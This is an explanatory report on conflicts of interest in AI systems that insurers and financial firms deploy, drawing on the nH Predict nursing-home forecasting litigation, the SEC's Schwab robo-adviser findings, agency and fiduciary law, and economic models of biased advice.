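# Dual loyalty in AI systems that insurers, hospitals and financial firms deploy to patients and clients

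## How an AI system comes to serve two parties

Insurers, hospitals and financial firms use software to help decide how long a patient stays in care, how to invest a client's savings or how to answer a customer's question. The patient or client depends on the result, but the organisation that chose the software and sets its instructions may gain from a different one. Medical ethicists call this conflict dual loyalty when a doctor faces it, and the term also fits the software.

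In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage its members' nursing-home care, and naviHealth's forecasting software, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On day 17 the insurer stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news outlet STAT that her medical notes recorded pain at the top of the scale, and that she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She had to spend down her savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, while she fought the decision. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. naviHealth told the reporters that it uses the tool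 only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. Records the reporters obtained show one of its medical directors citing the 16.6 days shortly before the denial.

The other case is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser, which is an automated service that builds and manages an investment portfolio. Between 2015 and 2018, the service kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). For a client with $50,000, that would be $3,000 to $14,700. Charles Schwab, the brokerage that ran the service, moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden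 Fees* (2022), found that the firm's own data showed clients earning less under most market conditions because of the cash. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Terms

Walter and the saver are the persons served, meaning the patients, plan members, clients or users whose care, money or questions the system handles. Security Health Plan and Schwab are the deployers, meaning the organisations that put the system into use and set its instructions. In Walter's case, the deployer did this through a contractor.

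*Dual Loyalty among Military Health Professionals* (London, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2006) defines dual loyalty as a conflict between a clinician's duties to a patient and obligations to a third party such as an employer, an insurer or the state. An army doctor who must decide whether a soldier can return to combat faces this conflict.

Serving two parties is not always improper. A doctor who examines someone claiming disability benefits does not work for the claimant alone, and London and colleagues accept this so long as the claimant can freely give informed consent. *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (Suh, Robinson and Kaplan, 2025) similarly distinguishes cases where a clinician favours others for the sake of fairness across patients from cases where outside pressure compromises a patient's care.

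Dual loyalty in an AI system means that people expect the system to serve one party while it runs on the instructions of another. The software has taken no professional oath and has no loyalties of its own, and the duties remain with the deployer.

A deployer has a conflict of interest when it gains from an outcome that is worse for the person served, whether or not it acts on that interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* similarly defines a conflict in medicine by the risk that a secondary interest, typically money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the patient's welfare.

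The duty of loyalty legally obliges an agent or a fiduciary (someone whom the law holds to a high standard because another person relies on them) to put the interests of the person they serve ahead of their own. Investment advisers in the United States owe this duty to their clients. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must either eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser can therefore have a conflict without breaking the law, which is why the SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose its conflict.

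### Three arrangements

What a person can reasonably expect from an AI system depends on their relationship to it. The forecast in Walter's case came from a tool that helps the insurer make decisions about patients. Patients don't choose or use such a tool, and some never see its output. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the forecast report only after filing a legal complaint, though naviHealth said that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients. Patients can expect an accurate assessment of their condition under the published coverage rules, with reasons and a way to contest the result, but they can't expect an insurer's software to take their side. A benefits claimant can expect roughly the same of the examining doctor.

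A robo-adviser acts for the client, who hands over both the money and the decisions. The firm that provides it owes him a duty of loyalty, and he can expect the portfolio to serve his goals. If the firm earns more from one allocation than from another, he can expect it to tell him before he agrees.

Conversational agents are harder to classify. A customer asks about a loan or an insurance plan, and a language model answers like a knowledgeable adviser. Before the customer's first message, the company has supplied a system prompt, instructions that the customer normally does not see and that may favour the company's own products. Whether the company owes a duty of loyalty depends on its line of business and on how personal the advice is. The SEC's 2019 interpretation leaves open how far the law applies to "impersonal" investment advice, meaning advice that does not purport to meet the needs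 of specific individuals. A chatbot that asks for the customer's age and savings before it answers does not fit that description well. At a minimum, customers can expect true statements and a clear indication of whose system is replying. Many will probably expect more because the exchange feels like advice, but the company may not owe them more.

### How Medicare Advantage pays its plans

Walter's insurer ran a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays providers for each service, while in Medicare Advantage the US government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide the same benefits, which is why an insurer might want her stay to be short. Medicare Advantage covered 55% of eligible people in 2025 and cost $494 billion in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage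 Program Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

An insurer first submits a bid, the monthly amount it would accept to cover an average member, including administrative costs and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark. For most plans the benchmark is between 95% and 115% of what Medicare expects to spend per person in the county under the traditional programme, plus a bonus for plans with high quality ratings. If the bid is above the benchmark, the plan receives the benchmark and its members pay the difference as a premium. If the bid is below the benchmark, the plan receives its bid plus a rebate of 50%, 65% or 70% of the difference, depending on its quality rating. The plan must spend the rebate on extra benefits, lower charges or lower premiums for members.

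If the benchmark is $1,200 a month and a plan with a 65% rebate bids $1,000, the plan receives $1,000 plus $130 of the $200 difference for a member of average health. Medicare keeps the other $70. Medicare also adjusts the payment for age, diagnoses and other characteristics, so a plan receives more for a member whose care is likely to cost more.

None of these amounts depends on how much care the member uses that month. Suppose the plan pays $500 a day for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation. If the stay ends five days early, the plan saves $2,500, while its income from Medicare stays the same. A central concern about fixed payment per person is that insurers may deny services to raise profits, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022),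 a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog.

The plan also pays for hospital care, which gives it a reason to avoid discharging patients too early. If a patient goes home too soon, falls and returns to hospital at a cost to the plan of $15,000, the plan loses money on the early discharge. But it still saves money on average by ending the stay whenever doing so raises the chance of readmission by less than one in six ($2,500 ÷ $15,000). The plan's accounts also leave out the patient's pain and her family's unpaid work.

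### Review and appeal

In prior authorisation, a provider sends the plan a request before a service, and the plan's clinical staff check whether the service is medically necessary and meets the coverage rules. Insurers made nearly 53 million such decisions for Medicare Advantage members in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and 95% of members are now in plans that require prior authorisation for a skilled nursing stay. Traditional Medicare rarely uses prior authorisation. A patient whose request is refused can go without the service, pay for it herself or appeal, first to the insurer that refused her and only then to an independent body.

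Continued-stay review comes later, and it is what ended Walter's coverage. The patient is already in the facility and the insurer reviews whether to go on paying. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, so there can be a good deal of time to argue over. Once the plan decides to stop, the steps are quick:

- The facility gives the patient a written notice at least two days before coverage ends.
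- The patient has until noon on the day before the end date to ask for a review, as Medicare's guide *Fast appeals* explains.
- A request made in time bypasses the plan and goes straight to an independent reviewer, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.)
- The reviewer decides by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs.

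Patients who lose can go on to an administrative law judge, then to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court. In January 2025, Medicare Advantage members who miss the noon deadline gained further fast-track rights, according to the bulletin *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*. Since the same month, a plan that has lost an appeal has had to explain what has changed in the patient's condition before it issues another notice, according to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra, one of the two companies that review these appeals for Medicare.

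If the independent reviewer agrees with the plan, the patient may have to pay for every day after the end date, and the later appeals are slow. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg and was forecast to need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the forecast date. She lost her first two appeals but stayed for nearly three months, and the bill was almost $40,000. A judge then ruled that she should have had full coverage. A patient with less money, or less confidence of winning, might well have gone home when the payments stopped.

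### The insurers' case

Insurers say that they review care to prevent waste and hold down costs, and the argument has merit. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive. Ross and Herman report in the same investigation that for decades these facilities earned large margins by keeping patients as long as possible, and that some billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. Many experts think that these patients often do better at home. Ending a needless stay harms nobody, and a plan that expects to spend less can bid lower and receive a larger rebate to fund its members' benefits. On this view, the insurer is balancing one member's interests against those of all the others. The National Academies use a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two legitimate duties.

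The strength of this argument depends partly on where the savings go. A plan's bid includes its profit, and savings made after bidding do not increase that year's rebate. Private plans have also never generated savings for Medicare, according to KFF's *How Medicare Pays Medicare Advantage Plans*, partly because Congress wanted payments high enough to attract insurers and fund extra benefits. The argument also applies only to wasteful care. Plans must provide the basic benefits of traditional Medicare, so an insurer that ends a stay that still meets Medicare's rules is withholding care it owes, however it uses the savings.

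### What evidence of disloyalty has to show

A conflict of interest is easy to find but proves little about what a system does. Calling a system disloyal requires evidence that the deployer's interests diverge from those of the person served, that the system's output shifts towards the deployer's interests, and that the person is worse off as a result.

Contracts and payment rules usually determine whether the interests of the deploying organization and the patient or client diverge. Their interests may diverge on some questions but not others. For example, an insurer and a patient both want the patient to avoid a fall.

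To show that a deployer's incentive has changed a system's output, researchers need a baseline, an estimate of what the output would have been if the deployer had nothing to gain. Clinicians without a stake could judge the same cases, or researchers could run the same system with the incentive removed. They would also have to look at how the deployer uses the output, because even a forecast that is right on average can be used in a way that puts the burden of its errors on patients. Suppose three patients need 10, 16 and 22 days of care, and the software forecasts 16 for each of them. The forecast is right on average. If the plan stops paying on day 16, however, the overestimate costs it nothing, because the first patient has already gone home by then. The patient who needs 22 days loses six days of coverage, which saves the plan $3,000 at $500 a day.

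Harm has to be proved separately, because a shorter stay can be the right one. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes how a patient named Sullivan took her dispute with UnitedHealthcare to an administrative law judge. The judge sided with the company even though it sent no representative. Such a ruling settles what the plan had to cover, which is not quite the same as whether the patient fared worse.

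The test does not include motive, which the National Academies regard as usually impossible to ascertain and intrusive to investigate. They are also wary of judging decisions by their results, because the people affected often cannot assess a decision and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. That is a good reason for rules that act on conflicts before anyone has proved harm, but an accusation against a particular system still needs that proof.

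On the published record, Walter's case meets two of the three conditions. Her plan gained from a shorter stay, and a judge found that it had withheld money due to her. Whether the forecast influenced the decision is still in dispute, and one patient's case cannot show whether the forecasts are generally too short. The SEC's findings against Schwab cover all three conditions. The bank earned income from the cash, the agency's enforcement director attributed the allocation to "how much money the company wanted to make", and the firm had itself analyzed the cost to clients. However, those findings come from a settlement, and no court has tested them.

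## What legal and economic theory predicts

The law of agency imposes a duty of loyalty on people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers acting for their clients. Whether software owes its users a similar duty depends on whom it acts for, and most deployed systems probably act for the deployer.

### Whose agent the software is

In law, an agency relationship begins when two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty in all matters within the relationship. This duty supplements the principal's instructions, which can't cover every situation in advance.

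In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) point out that software fits agency law badly. It cannot consent to serve anyone, and the penalties that discipline human agents, such as lost pay and damages, do not deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore do not want courts to treat an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense. They worry that companies would use the label to escape liability. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its customer-service software was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

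A hidden conflict of interest is one of those harms. In their example, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. In one version, the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive shop, perhaps including a commission. The purchase is within the user's limit and he may be pleased with it, but he has paid $50 more than he needed to and can't easily find out.

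AI companies' rules for their models leave room for such conflicts. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In one example, a shop called Acme tells the model to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply is to decline and offer something similar from Acme. Desai and Riedl conclude that if that model were an AI agent, it would legally be the agent of the deploying company, not of the user.

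This is a conditional argument, not a court ruling. It rests on Acme's control, since Acme wrote the instructions that take priority when it and the user disagree. The arrangement is not improper in itself. Acme's human sales staff also work for Acme, and customers know it. The same order of priority lets a company stop users from producing defamatory material. The problem arises when a user reasonably believes the system is working for him, as the phonograph buyer did.

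Agency law calls a person who deals with somebody else's agent a third party. The agent owes the third party no loyalty, but the principal must honour the contracts that the agent is authorised to make. By analogy, a customer could probably hold Acme to a price that its chatbot quoted, but could not complain that the chatbot failed to mention a cheaper shop. Frances Walter, the nursing-home patient, was even further removed, because the forecasting software made her no offer and answered none of her questions. Her protection came from Medicare's coverage rules. Clients of a robo-adviser are in a stronger position, because investment law imposes a duty of loyalty on the firm regardless of how its software is classified.

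### Proposals for loyal systems

Developers could design software to be loyal to its users even if the law does not require it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and prioritises the user's interests. *AI loyalty* proposes that developers remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the system's maker money, and prominently flag any they cannot remove. It also proposes that users or auditors be able to see what goals the system pursues. The proposal does not rely on disclosure alone, because firms tend to bury disclosures in terms of use that nobody reads. Where the law forbids burying them, users see so many notices that they dismiss them.

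Aguirre and colleagues also propose that a provider should earn revenue from people's use of an assistant, not from what the assistant does. Under this rule, a provider could charge a subscription but not take a commission on phonographs. The rule works less well for insurers. A Medicare Advantage plan's fixed monthly payment would comply, but the conflict over the length of stays would remain. The rule would have to cover profit as well as revenue to address that conflict, and an insurer that pays for care out of a fixed budget could hardly comply with the broader rule.

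Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the fiduciary duty falls on the company, not the software. Some fiduciary relationships arise by legal category, as with trustees. Others arise from the facts, when one party controls matters central to another's welfare, the other cannot protect herself, and the first has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in her interest. Lange argues that a company can give this undertaking through design, because an assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as attentive to the user and invites her to rely on it. Whoever controls the system then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

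On this account, a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. Suppose a trustee puts trust money into a business that also pays her. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, since she owed the beneficiary a decision that her own interest had not touched. Correcting a system's outputs therefore does not cure the conflict. If a company finds that its assistant flatters users to keep them talking and trains it to stop, the answers improve, but the company still gains from longer conversations and still decides how the next version will behave.

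Lange takes the remedy from fiduciary law. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must keep the conflict from shaping decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement targets from those who decide how the system treats users. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. That last step could apply to many commercial assistants, because developers often train them on the engagement measures that create the conflict, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

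This standard is stricter than US investment law, where full disclosure and consent can be enough, but Lange limits it to assistants that people use long enough to come to rely on them. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months qualifies. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot one question probably does not have this kind of relationship with the bank, and a patient who never saw the insurer's forecast certainly did not rely on it.

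### Shareholders and other members

Much of the criticism of such duties comes from an earlier debate about social media. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) restates his proposal that the law should treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries" of the people whose data they collect, because these people depend on the companies and are vulnerable to them. Khan and Pozen (2019) had already criticized this proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, arguing that it encourages complacency about the power of online platforms and could lead lawmakers to give up on stronger regulation.

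Khan and Pozen's main example was Facebook. Introducing a symposium on their essay, they argue that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders, to whom its directors already owe fiduciary duties. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. Unlike a doctor or lawyer, Facebook also provides access to a network, not expert judgement. Users can hardly give informed consent when, according to surveys, more than two-thirds do not know that the company collects data to classify their interests.

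Only some of these objections apply well to insurers and financial firms. A robo-adviser does offer expert judgement, and its clients pay for it, directly or through the returns they give up. But the point about structure applies well. Calling a Medicare Advantage plan a fiduciary would not change the fixed payment that gives it a reason to shorten stays.

The objection about shareholders has a firm legal basis. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, a standard rule that Laster (2024) restated in *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*, in a Delaware case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. But Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, argues that these duties do not really conflict with duties to users, because Delaware law requires directors to act within the law. If a statute obliged a company to put its users first, directors who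 deliberately ignored it would risk personal liability, even if the breach raised profits. Tuch adds that a strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, and that financial firms already operate under them despite similar conflicts.

Tuch answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Schwab's robo-adviser business owed its clients a duty of loyalty, yet the SEC found that it had failed to tell them what its cash allocation was costing them. A legal duty can have little effect if clients cannot see the breach. Tuch also concedes that the model's supporters need to be more specific about what the duties would require.

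Health insurers can also object that they owe something to all their members, so software that took each patient's side without limit would fail the rest. The loyalty proposals address this only briefly. Aguirre and colleagues accept that a system could be loyal to a group, but note that combining the members' preferences is difficult and that the word "loyalty" then fits less well. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

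A duty to the whole pool of members can justify strict coverage rules that apply to everyone, but not enforcing those rules more strictly than they are written or making errors that mostly run in one direction. Software that served only the members would flag stays about to end too soon as readily as stays that had gone on too long, since both mistakes harm members. If an insurer's system flags only the stays that have gone on too long, concern for the pool does not fully explain it.

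### A small weight on the firm's margin

The legal arguments concern what a deployer owes. Economic models help to show what a conflict does to a system's output, and how small a bias can be and still change the result. Suppose a financial firm's software gives each product a score:

score = (1 − *w*) × value to the client + *w* × the firm's margin

Here *w* is the weight on the firm's own profit, from 0 (only the client counts) to 1 (only the firm counts). Value and margin are both in dollars.

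| Product | Value to client | Firm's margin | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 100 | 90.5 |
| B | 97 | 40 | 97 | 91.3 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 70 | 67 |

Product A is best for the client. It scores 100 − 95*w* and B scores 97 − 57*w*, where *w* is the weight the system gives to the firm's gain, so B scores higher than A once *w* exceeds 3/38, or about 0.08. If the system recommends B, the client loses $3 and the firm gains $35. Across 100,000 clients, the clients lose $300,000 and the firm gains $3.5 million.

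The same weight has no effect when the choice is not close. Product C earns the firm as much as B, but it would not beat A until *w* passed 0.46. An auditor who checked only whether the software recommends plainly bad products would find nothing wrong at a weight of 0.1. B is a good product, and its $3 shortfall is well within the range of honest disagreement among advisers.

The bias would show up only across many close decisions. If margins are unrelated to quality, an unbiased system should pick the higher-margin product in about half of all near-ties. With a weight of 0.1 and the margins above, the system picks that product whenever it is less than about $3.90 worse for the client. Detecting the bias this way requires data on margins, which the firm has but its clients usually don't. The source code might not show the weight either, because a system that learns from sales revenue can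 come to favour profitable products without anyone setting a value for *w*.

### Why biased advice carries less information

In the ranking example, the client accepts whatever the software recommends. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why even a client who knows about the bias cannot fully correct for it. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) adapts their model to machine learning.

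An adviser knows something that a client does not, such as the share of her savings she should put into a certain fund. Before hearing the advice, the client considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely to be right. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the client cannot check it. She then decides what share to invest. Her loss is the square of the difference between that share and the right one. The adviser's loss is calculated the same way, but its target is higher by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because the fund pays it a commission. Both sides know *b*.

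If *b* is 1/20, the adviser wants the client to invest five percentage points more than is best for her. If she believed its exact figures, it would add five points to each of them. She could subtract five, but an adviser that expected this would add ten, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure it gives her.

Rough statements can still be credible, because exaggerating them would push the client's investment too far past the adviser's own target. In the most informative stable outcome, the adviser can say only "low" (a right share below 2/15, or about 13%), "middle" (between 2/15 and 7/15, or about 47%) or "high" (above 7/15). The client then invests the average of that range, which is about 7%, 30% or 73%. Suppose the right share is 10% and the adviser would like her to invest 15%. If it says "low", she invests 7%, which is eight points below its target. If it says "middle",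 she invests 30%, which is 15 points above, so the adviser does better by truthfully saying "low".

At each cut-off, the adviser is indifferent between two neighbouring messages, so its target lies exactly halfway between the client's two responses. This makes each range 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *N* messages, these increases add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must be less than 1 to leave room for the first range, which limits the number of messages. At *b* = 1/20, the total is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three. The remaining 0.4 is divided equally among the three ranges, which makes the first range 2/15 wide.

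| Adviser's bias (percentage points) | Most messages it can convey | Client's typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 | 1 | 28.9 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. At a bias of 25 points, the adviser has only one message left, which gives the client no information.

The loss of information hurts the client more than the bias would have. If she had let the adviser decide, she would have been off by five points every time, compared with a typical error of nearly 13 points when she keeps control and treats the advice with suspicion. This favors delegating to a robo-adviser, but only if its bias is as small as the client believes. The adviser also does worse than it would if it told the truth and were believed, so both would gain if it could bind itself to honesty. An enforceable duty of loyalty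 could do this, but disclosure alone does not, because the client in the model already knows the size of the bias.

The model assumes that nobody can check the advice, but advice from software can be checked. An auditor can put the same case to a system many times and, with the deployer's permission, read its instructions. Desai and Riedl suggest that a requirement to avoid conflicts in commercial transactions may be clear enough for companies to build systems that meet it and then show that they do. Advice that comes with such proof is worth more than the model predicts.

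### When users can work around the bias

In theoretical models from 2026, the user has private information about what she wants, and the system decides what to do with her request. She can word the request strategically, and the system may anticipate this.

*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) starts with a shopping site that offers two pairs of headphones, one at $25.20 and a slightly better-rated one at $39.99. The site earns an extra commission for ranking the expensive pair first, but suffers a loss when a user is dissatisfied. If the commission is smaller than the loss, the site has reason to follow the query, and a user who asks for the cheapest pair sees it first. If the commission equals or exceeds the loss, the site can rank the expensive pair first whatever the user types.

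The comparison also applies to insurance. In the earlier example, a plan saves $2,500 by ending a nursing-home stay five days early. If the patient was entitled to those days and wins an appeal, the plan pays the $2,500 it already owed. The plan therefore saves money on nursing-home bills unless every such patient appeals and wins. Appeals can reduce the gain from a wrongful denial, but they cannot make it unprofitable unless losing also costs the plan extra, such as through a penalty, legal fees or a hospital readmission.

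Aryal and colleagues prove that, for ranked lists in general, a user's query can influence the source only if the user and the source at least partly agree about which results suit which requests. When the source's bias is large enough, the same ranking is best for the source whatever the user wants, so her query makes no difference. With ten results, this always happens if the source wants to shift every item by at least 8.5 places.

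Below that point, rewording a request can help. When the researchers searched a real shopping site for headsets with a maximum price of $19, the second result cost $21 but the rest of the first page was under the limit. Making a request less precise can also help. In one of their examples, a source shows an item only if it expects the user to rank it better than 1.9 on average. A user who ranks four headphones in exact order sees only her favourite. If she calls her top two a tie, each has an expected rank of 1.5, and the source shows both. Finding the best rewording is computationally intractable in general, but the paper gives fast methods for common cases and a way to flag results that may have displaced ones the user would have preferred.

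In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, the user supplies data and the system trains a model on it. Aryal and colleagues find that when the two sides disagree about a single quantity, and every value is equally likely beforehand, the user has no influence once the bias reaches 1/4, the same limit as in the advice model. With several quantities, she can have influence at any level of bias if the system's prior beliefs are symmetric around their average. She can be exact about what the two sides agree on and vague only about what they dispute. Similarly, a bank's customer might trust its chatbot on how to block a stolen card but doubt its advice on which card to get.

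Their experiments used credit, census, school-admission and loan data with two types of model. In all eight combinations of data and model, strategic reporting did better on average than a baseline in which the system ignored the user's report. But several of the gains were small compared with their spread, and in one combination strategic reporting beat the baseline in only half of the trials. When the researchers added noise to the learning process, users with census data did worse by reporting strategically.

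Both papers assume that the user knows how the system is biased, or can learn it from experience. A regular shopper might learn it, but someone who needs a nursing home once probably will not. The methods also work only if the user makes a request and can rephrase it. Walter never made a request, because the insurer's contractor ran the forecast on her without asking what she wanted.

These models do not show how large the bias is in practice. Raising the weight on the firm's margin from 0.07 to 0.09 would have switched the client from product A to product B. In the querying experiments, Aryal and colleagues used real product listings and flight bookings but assigned the biases at random. The SEC's order in the Schwab case shows how much cash the portfolios held, but the bias is the difference between that amount and what an adviser with nothing to gain would have chosen. Calculating it would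 take data on margins, savings targets and the software's settings. Deployers hold that information, and outsiders seldom see it unless a court or regulator demands it.

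## What the lawsuits over nH Predict have brought to light

nH Predict, the software that forecast Frances Walter's stay in a nursing home, is the subject of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, which owns the software's maker, naviHealth. The plaintiffs are patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the estates of patients who have died. They allege that the company let the software decide when to stop paying for care, and UnitedHealth replies that its doctors make those decisions. No court has decided who is right. But since the case began in November 2023 it has produced sworn statements about how naviHealth uses the forecasts, and a court order to hand over internal documents.

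### How nH Predict makes a forecast

The software compares a patient with earlier patients. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs list the inputs as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and put the database behind the comparison at six million patients. The company lists the outputs in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief that relies on sworn declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler. The tool estimates:

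- how long the patient will stay in the skilled nursing facility
- how much physical function she may regain there
- how intensive her therapy will be
- how likely she is to go back to hospital
- how much help she will need from caregivers after discharge
- where similar patients went when they left

The length-of-stay figure reflects when similar patients left, whether because they had recovered, had family who could take them in, or had an insurer that stopped paying. If insurers cut short some of the past stays in the database, an uncorrected forecast would be shorter as a result but would look like a normal recovery time. Outsiders can't check whether naviHealth corrects for this, because the court has let UnitedHealth withhold the data and rules behind the tool.

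UnitedHealth's plans began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019, when naviHealth took over managing their post-acute care. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year for $2.5 billion. The plaintiffs, citing STAT's reporting, allege that the tool's creator meant it to save insurers money on post-acute care. UnitedHealth denies this and describes the tool as a planning aid. If staff know roughly when a patient will go home, they can arrange home care or order safety devices in time.

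### From a forecast to a denial

Suppose a woman enters a skilled nursing facility after breaking her hip, and nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay. According to UnitedHealth Group, a care coordinator (a nurse, physical therapist or other licensed professional) follows her case. About 1,500 coordinators do this work for patients already in a facility. The coordinator uses the forecast to plan the discharge and to help choose the next review date, but the coordinator decides the date.

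Say she chooses day 14. She collects the facility's notes and judges whether the patient still needs to be there. If so, she approves more days. If she can't tell, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who can deny coverage. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, or roughly one for every 16 coordinators across all its work.

The medical director applies Medicare's test, which includes whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation and whether, in practice, only an inpatient facility can provide it. If the director decides that the patient doesn't meet the test, she receives a notice of non-coverage with an end date. She can then file a fast appeal with an independent reviewer, which entitles her to a more detailed explanation of the decision.

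The forecast can affect whether a patient loses coverage, even if the medical director never sees it, by influencing when the plan reviews the stay. A plan must review a stay before ending it, so the review schedule determines how many chances it has to do so. Suppose each review independently has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a stay that should continue. The patient's chance of wrongly losing coverage is then 10% with one review and 27% with three. UnitedHealth says its periodic reviews are consistent with the assessments Medicare requires, the first of which is due by the eighth day. That explains why the plan conducts reviews, but not how much the forecast influences their dates.

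### Gene Lokken

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to his estate in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, he entered a nursing home as a hospice patient, weak and in constant pain. After a month he began to improve. In late June his orthopaedic doctor replaced the splint with a removable boot and cleared him to start physical therapy.

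UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July, then stopped, telling him in a letter that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". By then he had had about two and a half weeks of therapy after a month of lying still, and his therapist had noted "Paralysis/Weakness". UnitedHealth rejected the family's appeal on the grounds that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. He stayed in the facility until he died in July 2023, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care.

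In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the dates of coverage and that Lokken had therapy in early July. It denies ignoring his records or wrongly refusing him coverage, and says it doesn't know what the family paid.

The estate's account of Lokken's care doesn't give the number of days nH Predict estimated for him or connect that estimate with 20 July. The plaintiffs allege that staff refuse requests for the forecast reports and call them proprietary, but naviHealth told STAT in 2023 that it routinely shares its findings with doctors and patients. Lokken's story as pleaded is evidence that an insurer stopped paying while he was still in therapy, but much weaker evidence that software made the insurer stop.

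### Two accounts of the same tool

Much of what the plaintiffs allege about staff comes from STAT. Ross and Herman, who had reported Walter's case in March 2023, published a second investigation that November, based partly on what staff told them. The plaintiffs cite it for their most specific allegation, that naviHealth told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed those who did not.

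| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage? | The software, in place of doctors | Only physicians, who do not rely on the software |
| What do care coordinators do? | Follow the forecast or face discipline | Approve care or refer the case, but never deny |
| Does the tool affect prior authorisation? | Yes, the company uses it to refuse requests | Physicians never relied on it to refuse, and coordinators stopped using it in May 2023 |
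| Does it affect rehabilitation and long-term acute hospitals? | Their cases include refusals of such care | naviHealth does not use it there |
| How do appeals turn out? | Over 90% of denials reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal | Denies the figures as they concern its own plans, or says it lacks the information |

The company's answers about physicians, coordinators and types of facility come from the Druga and Vogler declarations, which were made under oath. The denial of the 1% target comes from UnitedHealth Group's formal answer to the complaint, which its lawyers drafted.

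The appeal figures are the weakest part of the complaint. The plaintiffs plead the 90% figure "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. They call it an error rate, though it could only describe the denials that people appealed. It also covers only the insurers' internal appeals and hearings before judges, and omits fast appeals heard by independent reviewers. The 0.2% figure comes from a KFF study of the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare.

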